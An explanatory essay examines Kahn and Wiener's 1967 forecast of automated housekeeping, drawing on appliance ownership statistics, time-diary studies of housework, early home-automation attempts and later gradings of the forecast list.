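# Kahn and Wiener's 1967 Forecast of Automated Housekeeping and Home Maintenance

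## What Kahn and Wiener forecast in 1967

In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony J. Wiener published a list of one hundred technical innovations that they expected by 2000. Number 25 was "Automated or more mechanized housekeeping and home maintenance". The list ranges from lasers and tropical agriculture to lunar bases and programmed dreams, and only a handful of entries concern the home. Kahn and Wiener did not explain item 25, name a machine that would fulfil it, or set a measure for judging it, so whether it came true depends a good deal on how one interprets it.

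Kahn was a physicist and mathematician who became known for his work on nuclear war at RAND, the research arm of the US Air Force. He co-founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank, in 1961 and turned from military strategy to the long-term future in the mid-1960s. This background comes from Luke Muehlhauser's (2016) *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, a review for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy. Wiener, Kahn's colleague at Hudson, was a lawyer and political scientist. The list grew out of their work for the Commission on the Year 2000, a thirty-member group that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences created in October 1965. The sociologist Daniel Bell chaired it and the Carnegie Corporation paid for it, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Year 2000*, a wire story of August 1967. The commission's members wanted "baselines", a compilation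 of likely and possible developments from which to begin discussing policy, and they asked Kahn, a fellow member, to supply it.

### The two printings

The list of a hundred items first appeared in "The Next Thirty-Three Years", Kahn and Wiener's article in the summer 1967 issue of *Daedalus*, the Academy's journal. The issue was titled *Toward the Year 2000*, and the list is on pages 711 to 716. Their book, *The Year 2000*, followed later that year, with the list on pages 51 to 55. Item 25 has the same number and wording in both, but the article and the book introduce the list in different language.

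| | *Daedalus* article | *The Year 2000* |
|---|---|---|
| Title of the list | "Likely in the Next Thirty-Three Years" | "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century" |
| Introductory sentence | innovation "will almost certainly occur" | innovation is "probable" |
| Authors' own agreement | no figure | "about 90-95 per cent of these estimates" |
| Less confident lists beside it | none | 25 "less likely" items and ten "radical possibilities" |

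Within one year, Kahn and Wiener described the same hundred items as "likely," "very likely," "probable" and "almost certain." They do not seem to have chosen these words with much care, so it would be a mistake to build an argument on any one of them.

Kahn and Wiener explained their selection more fully in the article. They wrote that each of the hundred items was important enough to make a significant change by itself, and that none was "merely an obvious minor improvement on what currently exists". An innovation could be important because it was spectacular, like a rocket that crosses an ocean in half an hour, or because it was everywhere, like paper clothes. It could also make many other things possible, raise productivity in general, or matter a great deal to a few people, as a convenient artificial kidney would.

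They also put the items in a deliberate order. Numbers 1 to 25 were those that most people would consider "unambiguous examples of progress". Numbers 26 to 50 were controversial, because many people would want governments to restrain them. Kahn and Wiener included the remaining fifty because they were interesting and to show how easily one could fill such a list. Item 25 is the last of the uncontroversial innovations, and item 26 is the widespread use of nuclear reactors. Automation in "management and production" is item 28, among the controversial ones. Kahn and Wiener evidently expected people to welcome automation at home but argue about it in offices and factories.

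### How confident the authors were

The figure of 90 to 95 per cent comes from page 50 of the book. Kahn and Wiener wrote there that for each item "a responsible opinion can be found to argue a great likelihood" of success before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. The figure is the share of other people's estimates they accepted, not the probability that any single item would succeed.

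Muehlhauser considers two ways of turning the forecast into a probability. Kahn and Wiener may have expected 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations to arrive, or they may have meant that 90 to 95 of them had a "great likelihood", which could be anything from about 65 to 90 per cent. He prefers the higher interpretation because of the list of 25 less likely items that follows in the book. Kahn and Wiener described those as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities of roughly 17 to 83 per cent. If they thought everything on that list was less likely than everything on the hundred-item list, they must have given each of the hundred a probability above 83 per cent. On that basis Muehlhauser judges them badly overconfident, because the share of their forecasts that came true was lower than the probabilities they gave.

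Kahn and Wiener probably thought item 25 was at least 80 per cent likely, but they never said so. They disagreed with five to ten of the hundred estimates and did not say which. Item 25 could be one of these, though nothing in the text suggests it. They listed it among the unambiguous examples of progress, but that classification concerns whether people would welcome it, not whether it would happen.

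They also wrote on page xix that the book is not "an attempt to 'predict' any particular aspect of the future", and Bell's introduction describes it as a sketch of the constraints on social choice. In a Tufts University lecture on the same study, preserved in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Public Affairs; Herman Kahn*, Kahn said that no such study was yet done well enough to trust as a guide to policy.

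The disclaimer gives item 25 little protection. This is partly my interpretation, but Kahn and Wiener's own practice mostly settles it.

Muehlhauser takes the disclaimer to cover the broad political and economic scenarios that fill most of the book, not the concrete statements about technology. The *Daedalus* article supports this reading, because its warnings about surprises apply to the "surprise-free" projection, which assumes current trends continue, while the sentence that opens the list predicts that innovation "will almost certainly occur".

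### Three readings of the item

Kahn and Wiener's item 25 forecasts automated or more mechanized housekeeping, so it comes true if either happens. Housework is *mechanized* when a person does it with a machine that they still have to load, start, guide or empty, and *automated* when a machine does it from start to finish with little or no human attention. Someone who was almost sure of more mechanized housekeeping could put item 25 at 90 per cent while thinking automated housekeeping quite improbable, so we can't tell from Kahn and Wiener's confidence in the item how likely they thought automation was.

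The word "more" weakens the forecast further. It sets 1967 as the baseline, when washing machines and vacuum cleaners were already on sale, but gives no amount. Kahn and Wiener gave specific figures for other items, such as a television receiver for less than $20 (item 83) and copying at less than one cent a page (item 88). They could also have left out the "or". They used the word "automated" in five items (12, 20, 25, 54 and 57) and offered a weaker alternative to it only in item 25.

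Against this stands their own rule that no item was an obvious minor improvement. A quieter vacuum cleaner makes housekeeping slightly more mechanized, and by that rule it should not count. The wording and the rule together leave three readings:

- **More machines in the home.** Households in 2000 own and use more machines for housework than households did in 1967. This is all that the literal words require.
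- **A significant change in household work.** Machines noticeably alter how much housework people do, or what the work consists of. This is the literal wording plus the authors' rule about significance.
- **Work done without human attention.** Machines carry out whole chores by themselves. This takes "automated" alone and ignores the alternative.

A significant change in household work is probably closest to what Kahn and Wiener had in mind, since it fits both the "or" and the rule. However, they wrote the rule for a hundred items at once and counted paper clothes as significant merely for being everywhere, so a single new appliance in nearly every kitchen might have satisfied them.

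"Housekeeping and home maintenance" also covers two kinds of work: housekeeping, such as cleaning, laundry and washing up, and maintenance, such as repairs, painting and perhaps lawn care. Read strictly, the forecast requires progress in both, so kitchen appliances alone would meet only half of it.

### Related items on the lists

Four other entries come close to item 25 and help mark its limits. One is item 54, "Automated grocery and department stores", which places shopping outside item 25. Another is item 84, home computers to "run" the household and communicate with the outside world. Kahn and Wiener put "run" in quotation marks themselves, and the item seems to be about control and information rather than cleaning. A computer that manages the heating belongs under item 84, and counting it towards item 25 as well would credit one invention twice.

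Item 85, "Maintenance-free, long-life electronic and other equipment", overlaps with home maintenance, but it covers equipment that needs no repair rather than machines that do the repairs.

Item 25 does not mention robots. The entry nearest to a household robot is item 55, "Extensive use of robots and machines 'slaved' to humans", which does not mention homes. Engineers of the period called a mechanism a slave when it copied the movements of another, as did the remote manipulators that operators used to handle radioactive material. If Kahn and Wiener meant the word in that sense, item 55 is largely a forecast of teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance. They may equally have meant machines that serve people.

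Kahn and Wiener put "true" artificial intelligence (the quotation marks are again theirs) on the less-likely list, which suggests that they did not think item 25 required it. If the item did require it, the item could be no more probable than true artificial intelligence itself, which means at most 83 per cent on Muehlhauser's conversion, and would not belong on the more confident list. This inference applies only to the item as a whole. Kahn and Wiener could have believed that fully automated housekeeping required true artificial intelligence and still have been confident of item 25, because housekeeping could become "more mechanized" without it.

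### Bolder visions of the time

Other people in the 1960s made far more specific predictions about the automated home, and readers can easily misattribute the ones about robots to Kahn and Wiener.

Three years before Kahn and Wiener's list, Gordon and Helmer surveyed experts for RAND. Their *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questionnaires and see a summary of everyone's answers between rounds. Eighty-two people took part in six panels. The automation panel considered the widespread use of robots "for refuse collection, as household slaves, as sewer inspectors" as a single development. In their summary of the panels' forecasts, Gordon and Helmer expected "many menial robot services" by 2000, but they mentioned household robots by name only in their sketch of what was conceivable by 2100. The automation panel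 also considered a law to protect household and service jobs from automation, and rated it ineffective and undesirable.

Time's *The Futurists* (1966) reported bolder expert forecasts. In it, a housewife of 2000 plans the week's menu, puts the food into storage and feeds her program to a small computer. Experts at the Stanford Research Institute imagined mechanical arms that would fetch the food, cook it and serve it. Household robots would wash the dishes, vacuum the rugs, clean the windows, cut the grass and drop the garbage onto a conveyor belt under the street. These tasks include both housekeeping and home maintenance, and nobody would need to attend to them. The same passage cites Kahn on a different subject, his forecast of a pleasure-oriented society full of "wholesome degeneracy".

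CBS went further still in "At Home, 2001", an episode of Walter Cronkite's documentary series *The 21st Century* broadcast on 12 March 1967 (Open Culture, *Walter Cronkite Imagines the Home of the 21st Century … Back in 1967*, 2013). Smithsonian Magazine's *3D-TV, Automated Cooking and Robot Housemaids* describes the episode's kitchen, part of a mock-up by the manufacturer Philco-Ford. The cook gives the menu to an "automatic chef" by typewriter or punched card. A conveyor takes prepackaged ingredients from storage to a microwave oven, which cooks them in seconds, while another machine moulds plastic cups and saucers on the spot. After dinner that machine melts them down, along with any leftovers, so there is nothing to wash.

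Cronkite then visited M. W. Thring, a professor at Queen Mary College in London, who showed him small-scale models of what Thring called "the domestic housemaid of the future". The owner would teach the machine a task once, including rules such as not running over the baby, and it would repeat the task on command. It would have to manage doors and stairs, but Thring saw no reason for it to look human and thought it might have three or four hands. Between jobs it would put itself away in a cupboard and recharge.

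In April 1967 the chemist Glenn Seaborg, writing in the newsletter *The Futurist*, more or less assumed that households would keep a robot in the broom closet. Gizmodo's *Super-Intelligent Ape Chauffeurs By the Year 2020* reprints the passage, in which Seaborg suggests that 21st-century housewives who would rather not have a robot could have a live-in ape trained to clean and garden. The idea of the ape came from Gordon and Helmer's study, whose science panel had considered breeding intelligent animals for simple labour.

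When the *Daedalus* issue came out that summer, the New Zealand Press Association story opened by reporting that Americans could expect "computers and robots in the home" by 2000. It did not attribute the robots to a particular contributor. It included the pocket telephone, home computers, programmed dreams and artificial moons from Kahn's list, but not item 25.

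## What changed in homes between 1967 and 2000

US households owned more machines in 2000 than in 1967, and women spent far less time on housework. Both facts favour item 25. But shops already sold most of those machines in 1967, people still had to load and guide them, and researchers disagree about how much of the drop in housework time was due to the machines.

### Machines on sale in 1967

Americans could already buy most major household appliances in 1967. In September, General Electric advertised washing machines from about $210 in the trade magazine Merchandising Week (1967). The washers had a cool-down cycle to keep permanent-press clothes from wrinkling, and a matching dryer came in electric and gas versions. Westinghouse sold portable dishwashers, and the magazine reported in November that the company would raise its dealer prices for them. Frost-free refrigerators were also on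 sale, along with self-cleaning ovens, which General Electric had introduced in 1963. Amana launched a countertop microwave oven for households in 1967.

By the time Kahn and Wiener wrote, two of these machines had already automated a small chore rather than just mechanizing it. A frost-free refrigerator defrosts itself, and a self-cleaning oven burns off its grease at the press of a button, leaving only some ash to wipe up.

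Far fewer people owned the machines than could have bought them. The best ownership figures around 1967 are for 1953 and 1971, and they come from a weak source, a table that a user called pauluk (2004) copied from an old book onto an electricians' forum. In 1971, 92 per cent of homes had a clothes washer and 92 per cent a vacuum cleaner, but only 45 per cent had a dryer and 27 per cent a dishwasher. Linear interpolation between the two years suggests that about 35 per cent of homes had a dryer in 1967 and 21 per cent a dishwasher. The dishwasher estimate is probably too high, because sales were speeding up. A teaching dataset on R-universe has yearly figures, apparently US shipments in thousands, which rise from 720 for dishwashers in 1962 to 1,586 in 1967. The figure for washers rose only from 3,666 to 4,323 over the same period.

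### Ownership by 2000

The Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics agency, asked households about their appliances nine times between 1980 and 2001. *Appliances in U.S. Households, Selected Years, 1980-2001* gives the results. In the table below, the 1953 and 1971 columns come from pauluk, and the 1980 and 2001 columns come from these surveys.

| Share of US homes with (%) | 1953 | 1971 | 1980 | 2001 |
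|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes washer | 76 | 92 | 74 | 79 |
| Clothes dryer, electric or gas | 4 | 45 | 61 | 74 |
| Dishwasher | 3 | 27 | 37 | 53 |
| Separate freezer | 12 | 31 | 38 | 32 |
| Vacuum cleaner | 59 | 92 | – | – |
| Microwave oven | – | – | 14 | 86 |

The two halves of the table do not match well, so only changes within one series mean much. The apparent drop in washers from 92 per cent of homes to 74 per cent in the 1970s is almost certainly a difference between surveys. The *Buildings Energy Data Book* (2012) gives another series, with washers in 93 to 95 per cent of homes in most years, well above the official surveys. EPRI, the research institute of the US electric power industry, found Merchandising Week's ownership figures unreliable for some appliances and used census data instead.

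In the official surveys, microwave ovens spread the most, from 14 to 86 per cent of homes in 21 years. Ownership of dryers and dishwashers rose steadily, while ownership of washers barely rose. Nearly half of US households still had no dishwasher in 2001.

The microwave came closest to being a new household machine in this period, but it too was already on sale in 1967. The rest of the growth came from older machines reaching more homes. This growth fulfills item 25 if the item forecast only more machines in the home. It less clearly satisfies Kahn and Wiener's rule against obvious minor improvements. A microwave heats food quickly, but someone still has to prepare the food, put it in, set the timer and take it out.

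### Home maintenance

Automation made much less progress in home maintenance, the other half of the item. Programmable thermostats adjusted the heating on a schedule, but that is hardly maintenance. During the 1990s vinyl siding, which never needs painting, became the most common outside covering for new American houses. Because it removed the need for painting instead of automating the work, it is closer to item 85, the forecast of maintenance-free equipment.

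The clearest case of automation was the robot lawn mower. In 1995 the Swedish manufacturer Husqvarna began selling a solar-powered model that cut the grass without anyone pushing or steering it. Few households had one by 2000.

### Hours of housework

If machines had significantly changed household work, time-diary studies, in which people record what they did through a day, should show it. Diaries are more reliable than people's estimates of their weekly housework, which are about 50 per cent higher.

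The first large set of diaries dates from the 1920s, when the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) persuaded more than 2,000 homemakers, mostly middle-class women on farms and in villages, to record seven days of a typical week. USDA quotes Hildegarde Kneeland's 1926 summary, which reported an average of slightly over 51 hours of homemaking a week. A third of the women spent more than 56 hours.

The sociologist Joann Vanek compared published tables from these diaries with surveys from the 1960s. Her article "Time Spent in Housework" (*Scientific American*, 1974) reported that women with paid jobs did less housework than their mothers and grandmothers had, but that women without paid jobs spent as much time on it as women had fifty years earlier. Nearly every household appliance had spread during those fifty years.

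Gershuny and Harms (2016), in *Housework now takes much less time*, reject that conclusion. They analysed the original government diaries, many recovered from the US National Archives, alongside modern ones to follow rural women's housework over 85 years. The dispute bears only indirectly on item 25, because Vanek's data stop at about the time of the forecast. But if Vanek was right, appliances had spread for forty years without giving housewives any more free time, and there would be little reason to expect a different result over the next thirty.

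The World Economic Forum's *Why household appliances are the 20th century’s most disruptive technologies* repeats a far more dramatic claim, that cooking, laundry and cleaning took 58 hours a week in 1900 and 18 in 1970. If those numbers are right, most of the possible saving had already happened when Kahn and Wiener made their list.

The economist Valerie Ramey disputes them. In *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (2009), she linked old diary studies of particular groups to recent national surveys and found a much smaller fall. Prime-age women's housework dropped by about six hours a week between 1900 and 1965 and by another 12 between 1965 and 2005, while men's rose by 13 hours over the whole period. About two thirds of the decline for women therefore came after 1965, mostly within the years that item 25 covers. The figure of 18 hours in 1970 is also hard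 to believe because, in the national diaries, women averaged about 27 hours of cooking, cleaning and laundry in 1965 and 21 in 1975, including those with full-time jobs.

*Is anyone doing the housework?* (Bianchi and colleagues, 2000) provides the most useful evidence for 1967 to 2000. It uses diaries from representative samples of American adults in 1965, 1975, 1985 and 1995, and its housework totals exclude child care and shopping. Between 1965 and 1995, women's housework hours fell by almost half and men's roughly doubled. The table gives average weekly hours for people aged 25 to 64, based on 579 women and 469 men in 1965 and 493 women and 359 men in 1995. Core housework means cooking, washing up, cleaning and laundry. Other housework includes repairs, yard work and paying bills.

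| Hours a week | 1965 | 1995 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, core housework | 26.9 | 13.9 | −13.0 |
| Women, other housework | 3.1 | 3.6 | +0.5 |
| Men, core housework | 2.3 | 3.8 | +1.5 |
| Men, other housework | 2.6 | 6.2 | +3.6 |
| One woman and one man together | 34.9 | 27.5 | −7.4 |

The average woman did 12.5 fewer hours of housework a week in 1995 than in 1965, while the average man did 5.1 more. Their combined total fell by 7.4 hours, or 21 per cent. These averages are not limited to couples.

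Within that total, women did 13 fewer hours of core housework, such as cooking and cleaning, and men did only 1.5 more, so the pair's core housework fell by 11.5 hours, or 39 per cent. But their other housework rose from 5.7 hours to 9.8, perhaps because houses were bigger, home renovation was more popular and household finances were more complicated. This category contains most home maintenance, so machines did not reduce the time Americans spent looking after their houses and yards.

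The 1995 sample is small, so its averages are less stable. Diaries from 1998 and 1999 give almost the same total for the pair, 27.7 hours.

### Whether machines saved the time

Housework fell as machines spread, but that doesn't show that the machines caused the decline. The best-known argument that they did comes from the economists Jeremy Greenwood, Ananth Seshadri and Mehmet Yorukoglu, who in 2005 credited household technology with freeing women for paid work. According to the World Economic Forum's summary of their evidence, only a quarter of American houses had running water in 1890, and an average household had to bring in seven tons of coal and 9,000 gallons of water a year. In their account, pipes, electricity and appliances removed that labour, and married women went out to work.

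This explanation is convincing for the century as a whole but much less so for its last third, because by 1971 practically every American home already had a refrigerator and nine in ten had a washer. The microwave cannot explain the early part of the decline either. Women's housework fell by 6.3 hours a week between 1965 and 1975, half of the total fall between 1965 and 1995, but only 14 per cent of homes had a microwave in 1980. Dryers and dishwashers were spreading in those years and may have saved some time.

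The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that household technology had not reduced women's work, for two reasons. Standards rose, so once washing was easy, people expected clean clothes more often. Women also took on work that others had done before, because the home washing machine replaced laundresses and commercial laundries, and the car replaced deliveries. In *Less Work For Mother?*, a magazine version of the argument published in Invention & Technology, Cowan wrote that the average housewife did fifty to sixty hours of housework a week, the same as half a century earlier, despite her "dozens of motors and thousands of electronic chips".

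Once they had machines, some housewives did laundry almost every day. In a survey for U.S. Steel of 2,006 housewives, a quarter washed on six or seven days a week, and a quarter did ten or more loads a week, according to the McHenry Plaindealer (1968), an Illinois newspaper. This fits Cowan's account of rising standards, although a single survey cannot show an increase.

Cowan's argument is harder to support after 1965. According to *45-Year Trends in Women’s Use of Time and Household Management Energy Expenditure*, which used diaries of women aged 19 to 64, household work fell by 6.8 hours a week among employed women between 1965 and 2010 and by 16.6 hours among women without jobs. Cowan's fifty to sixty hours include shopping, which Bianchi and colleagues left out, but that difference cannot explain a fall of that size within one series. Standards may even have fallen. The Society Pages'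 *interpreting changing household patterns* (2015) reports that 96 per cent of women did some housework on their diary day in 1965 and 88 per cent in 2012, and interprets this as women putting less into housework generally.

Most of this dispute rests on the timing of two trends. Researchers knew that housework hours fell and appliance ownership rose, but not which of the people in their diaries owned which machines. Bittman, Rice and Wajcman (2004), in *Appliances and their impact*, used the 1997 Australian time-use survey, which recorded both people's housework and the appliances in their homes, to compare households with and without particular appliances. Owning an appliance was rarely associated with less housework for women, and was sometimes associated with more.

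Jonathan Gershuny replied in *Domestic equipment does not increase domestic work* (2004) that Bittman, Rice and Wajcman had mistaken a difference between households for a change over time. Suppose the people who buy dishwashers are the ones who cook large meals every evening. They will do more kitchen work than people who mostly eat sandwiches, even if the dishwasher saves them half an hour a day. Bittman and his colleagues were aware of this problem, but Gershuny did not think they had avoided it.

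I think Gershuny is right that the comparison cannot show that appliances add work. But it does give some reason to doubt that they saved much work, because a large saving should be visible even between rather different households.

Other causes mattered too. Bianchi and colleagues attribute about half of the 12-hour decline in women's housework to more women having paid jobs, marrying later and having fewer children. About 41 per cent of American women were in the labour force in 1967 and about 60 per cent in 2000, and the average household shrank from 3.3 people to 2.6. Families also ate out more and bought more prepared food. In the University of Michigan's *U.S. husbands are doing more housework while wives are doing less*, the economist Frank Stafford suggests that men's housework hours stopped rising after 1985 partly because paid work was plentiful in the 1990s.

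That leaves about six hours a week of the decline in women's housework for everything else, including machines, bought meals, lower standards and help from men. Machines could account for more than that only indirectly, if they were the reason women took jobs, as Greenwood and his co-authors believe. A direct saving of a few hours a week seems plausible to me, but the evidence does not support much more.

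### Attempts at automation

None of the appliances above could run a household by itself. Several people tried to build something that could, or predicted that someone would soon build it.

The first attempts to automate housekeeping used computers. In 1966, a year before the forecast, the Westinghouse engineer Jim Sutherland built the Electronic Computing Home Operator, or ECHO IV, from surplus parts and installed it in walnut cabinets in his family's home. It did the household accounts, and by 1968 the Sutherlands were extending it to store recipes, write shopping lists, control the temperature and switch appliances on and off. The programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's describes both ECHO IV and the Honeywell Kitchen Computer, which the department store Neiman Marcus advertised in 1969 for $10,600, about the price of a small suburban house. As far as anyone knows, nobody bought the Honeywell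 machine, which weighed around 150 pounds and stored recipes. It had no keyboard or screen, so the cook had to operate it with switches on the front panel, after a two-week programming course.

Price and awkwardness are enough to explain that failure, but these computers also had a more basic limitation. They handled information about housework, while people still did the physical work, so they fit item 84, on home computers, better than item 25. The same is true of home technology in 2000, by which time a personal computer with a cheap adapter could switch lights and appliances, and Electrolux had announced a refrigerator with a web browser and a barcode scanner for reordering food.

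At a robotics workshop in March 1975, MIT computer scientist Edward Fredkin said that someone could build a useful and economical household robot "almost immediately". His remarks were printed in Caltech's *Speaking . . . Robotics*. The robot would start with floors and perhaps the yard. A housewife would attach a handle to it and vacuum a room, and the robot would later avoid obstacles as it roughly repeated what she had done. If it missed a dirty spot, she would put the handle back on and show it. In time it would learn to pick up socks and take them to the laundry room. For harder problems, it could use "a big computer downtown".

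Fredkin expected to make the robot for $25,000, roughly $80,000 in 2000 dollars, if the initial run was about 250,000 robots. He guessed that the owners of a million large houses would pay that much because a domestic servant cost more. He thought the price might eventually fall to $10,000, when families would choose between a robot and a second car, and he put the market at over a trillion dollars in thirty years. He admitted that setting the table and washing the dishes would be "a little hard".

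Nobody built such a robot for the mass market in that time, and even the simplest part of Fredkin's plan, a robot vacuum, reached shops only after 2000. Fredkin probably underestimated how hard it is for a machine to locate itself in a cluttered room and distinguish a sock from a rug. He also based his price on mass production from the start, before anyone knew whether people would buy the robot.

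Of all the attempts before 2000, Frances Gabe's came closest to housekeeping without human attention. Gabe, an inventor in Newberg, Oregon, redesigned the house so that it would need no robot. Lemelson-MIT's *Frances Gabe* describes a ten-inch unit in the middle of each ceiling that sprayed the room with soapy water, rinsed it and blew it dry. The floors sloped towards the corners to drain. Dishes stayed in a cupboard that was also a dishwasher, and clothes hung in a closet that washed and dried them. Gabe spent forty years on the project, developed 68 devices for it and lived in the prototype.

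In 1989 the book *Future Stuff* gave the self-cleaning house a 50 per cent chance of reaching the market by 1995, at a cost of $30,000 to $40,000. *And Still to Come*, Leonard Richardson's 2008 retrospective on the book for Crummy, points out that the house was a single prototype, which Gabe was showing to visitors for $5 each, and that the estimate had no visible basis. Everything in a room had to be waterproof or sealed away before cleaning, so owners would have had to pack their books into watertight containers instead of dusting them. Richardson suspects that people lowered their standards for housework instead.

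## How reviewers have graded the forecast

Reviewers who have graded the hundred-item list generally find that a little under half of it came true by 2000. Richard Albright's panel, the most thorough of them, graded every item, but the published summaries of its study give no separate score for item 25. The only indication comes from an informal grading by Leonard Richardson, who did not count the item as a full success.

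### Albright's panel

For his study, Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, recruited eight judges with experience in a range of scientific fields, in industry and in universities. Each judge worked independently and gave every item one of five grades, which Muehlhauser lists in his review:

| Grade | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bingo | A truly remarkable prediction that came true |
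| 2 | Okay | A good prediction that came true |
| 3 | Not Yet | It has not happened but still might |
| 4 | Oops | Just wrong |
| 5 | What? | "What were they thinking?" |

Albright then averaged the eight grades for each item and counted the item as accurate if the average was 2 or lower.

This scale has no grade for a forecast that came partly true. A judge who thought housekeeping had become more mechanized but not automated would have had to choose between "Okay" and "Not Yet", and one judge's choice could decide the result. The next table uses invented grades to show how the averaging works.

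| Invented grades | Judges who think it happened | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight "Okay" | 8 | 2.0 | Accurate |
| Seven "Okay", one "Not Yet" | 7 | 2.125 | Inaccurate |
| Four "Bingo", four "Not Yet" | 4 | 2.0 | Accurate |

An item could therefore fail when seven of the eight judges thought it had come true, and pass when only four did, because the grades reflect both whether the innovation arrived and how impressive it was to predict it. Judges had little reason to call item 25 a remarkable prediction, since most of the machines were already on sale in 1967. A single "Not Yet" would have been enough to fail the item without a "Bingo" to offset it.

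Disagreement among the judges also makes an item more likely to fail, because only one grade is better than "Okay" and three are worse. According to Muehlhauser, the judges differed greatly in how many items they thought had occurred. They agreed most about plainly worded items, such as satellite broadcasts to home receivers, and least about ambiguous ones, such as "New techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills". Item 25 is closer to the ambiguous kind, because it contains an "or" and a "more" with no stated amount.

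Muehlhauser also points out that averaging ranked categories is technically improper, because the step from "Okay" to "Not Yet" may not be the same size as the step from "Oops" to "What?". He guessed that a different statistic would not change the overall results much, but he did not have the raw grades to check. Even if he is right about the list as a whole, a borderline item could easily be classified differently.

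By this method, about 45 per cent of the hundred items were accurate. The four highest-graded were cheap high-capacity communication (item 71), business use of computers (74), direct satellite broadcasting (82) and lasers (1). The four lowest-graded were long and short human hibernation (35 and 19), nuclear explosives for mining and other uses (27), and ground-based missile defence (79). Items 19 and 25 are both in the opening group of 25 innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered unambiguous progress, so being in that group did not guarantee a good grade.

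Bell Labs' abstract of the study, *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), divides the list into nine fields: infrastructure and transportation, health and humans, materials, defence, computers and communication, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle. The panel judged about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication correct, and 50 per cent or less in each of the other eight.

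Neither the abstract nor Muehlhauser's review gives the field or score of item 25. The average score for lifestyle, or for any other field, cannot substitute for the item's own score because it does not show which forecasts in that field passed.

### Two informal gradings

Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston who had worked with Albright, was surprised by the panel's low figure. He and his colleagues had found about 67 per cent of their own forecasts accurate, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had claimed 78 per cent for his. So Hines graded the hundred items himself and tried to be strict. He found that 49 per cent had clearly occurred by the turn of the century and another 25 per cent were close.

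Hines knew the panel's result before he started, so his grading is not an entirely independent check. It is useful mainly because he placed a quarter of the list between success and failure, a range for which Albright's scale has no grade. Hines did not publish his grades for individual items, and he remarked that much depends on fine points of wording.

Leonard Richardson, who also reviewed the forecast of a self-cleaning house in *Future Stuff*, graded Kahn and Wiener's list in 2008, colour-coding the items as full hits, partial hits or misses. His full hits include item 84, the home computer that would "run" the household, but not item 25, so he considered that one a partial hit or a miss. This is one person's opinion, but it agrees with the history of home computers and appliances up to 2000.

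### Why forecasts about computers did better

Albright attributes the success of the computing forecasts to sustained trends in the underlying technology. More capable components let engineers build more complex applications, and cheaper components let more people experiment, learn and contribute improvements that keep the trend going. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Someone who noticed such a trend in 1967 could have predicted a great deal about computers without knowing which products would succeed.

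Household work only partly fits this explanation. Appliances became cheaper and more common, but they mostly kept doing the same jobs. Falling prices were enough to mechanize housekeeping further, because that only required existing machines to reach more homes. They did not lead to the more complex applications that form the other half of Albright's loop.

Automated housekeeping needed machines that could see, move about and handle objects, and cheap chips met only part of that need. Experiments were also expensive. A teenager with a home computer could write a program and give copies to friends, but hardly anyone could build a household robot and let others improve it. Albright's explanation therefore accounts quite well for the success of item 84 and the slow progress of automation in item 25. It is less useful for explaining mechanization, which did not depend on this cycle of experimenting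 and sharing.

A few years before Albright's study, the economist John Kay also found, in *The future is not what it used to be*, that Kahn and Wiener's *Daedalus* article was more accurate about electronics than about anything else. He credited them with foreseeing fax machines, real-time banking and pocket phones, but found that very few of their predictions outside electronics had come true. There were no personal flying platforms, undersea colonies or artificial moons. He did not mention their housekeeping predictions.

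Kay thought Kahn and Wiener went wrong by projecting the earlier pace of change forward. Someone who lived from 1860 to 1960 saw electricity, and everything it powers, come into the home. In his view, nothing in the following decades compared, and people who believed otherwise were generalizing from electronics. Household appliances fit his argument because the machines that spread after 1967 mostly dated from the earlier period.

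He also remarked that automated grocery and department stores (item 54) were technically feasible "but we don't want them". For item 25, too, a reviewer has to decide whether an innovation must be in general use or only possible. Frances Gabe's self-cleaning house in Oregon worked well enough for her to live in, so automated housekeeping existed in one home. A reviewer might give Kahn and Wiener some credit for that if the test was only whether the technology existed, but would give them none if the test was how most people lived.

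### Whether Kahn and Wiener were overconfident

Muehlhauser compared Albright's result with Kahn and Wiener's confidence in their forecasts. He did not regrade the list himself, because he thought Albright's method was reasonable and a second assessment would add little. If Kahn and Wiener gave each item a probability above 83 per cent, as he inferred from their odds for the less-likely list, they should have expected at least 83 of the hundred to come true, whereas Albright's panel found that about 45 had.

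This error is large even compared with those of untrained people. Muehlhauser cites a review of early studies in which untrained people answered general knowledge questions of medium or hard difficulty. When they said they were 90 per cent sure, they were right 70 to 80 per cent of the time. He adds that forecasting decades ahead is probably harder than answering such questions, and that he found no evidence that Kahn and Wiener had practised matching their confidence to their results.

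Muehlhauser admits it is hard to imagine anyone expecting 90 of these items to come true, given how radical and specific many of them are. On his milder interpretation, Kahn and Wiener gave most items a 65 to 90 per cent chance, which was still overconfident, though less so.

The inference about 83 per cent assumes that even the least likely of the hundred items was more likely than anything on the less-likely list, which may not hold. Kahn and Wiener described the second list as "substantially less likely", which could be true of it as a whole even if a few of its items were as probable as the least likely of the hundred. However, they explained elsewhere in the book that they used betting odds to show how confident they were, which supports treating the odds as real probabilities. They added that such figures did not show how carefully they had worked them out.

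The charge of overconfidence also depends on how reviewers grade near misses. If Hines's close cases count as successes, the total rises from 49 to 74, which is within the milder range and not very far below 83. Counting them is generous, and Hines himself refused to do it. Still, strict grading explains part of the gap between Kahn and Wiener's confidence and their results.

None of this shows that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident about item 25 in particular. Forecasters are overconfident if, across many forecasts, fewer come true than their stated probabilities imply, and someone who gives ten forecasts a 90 per cent chance each should expect about one to fail. A high probability was also more reasonable for item 25 than for hibernation, because item 25 included an easier alternative.

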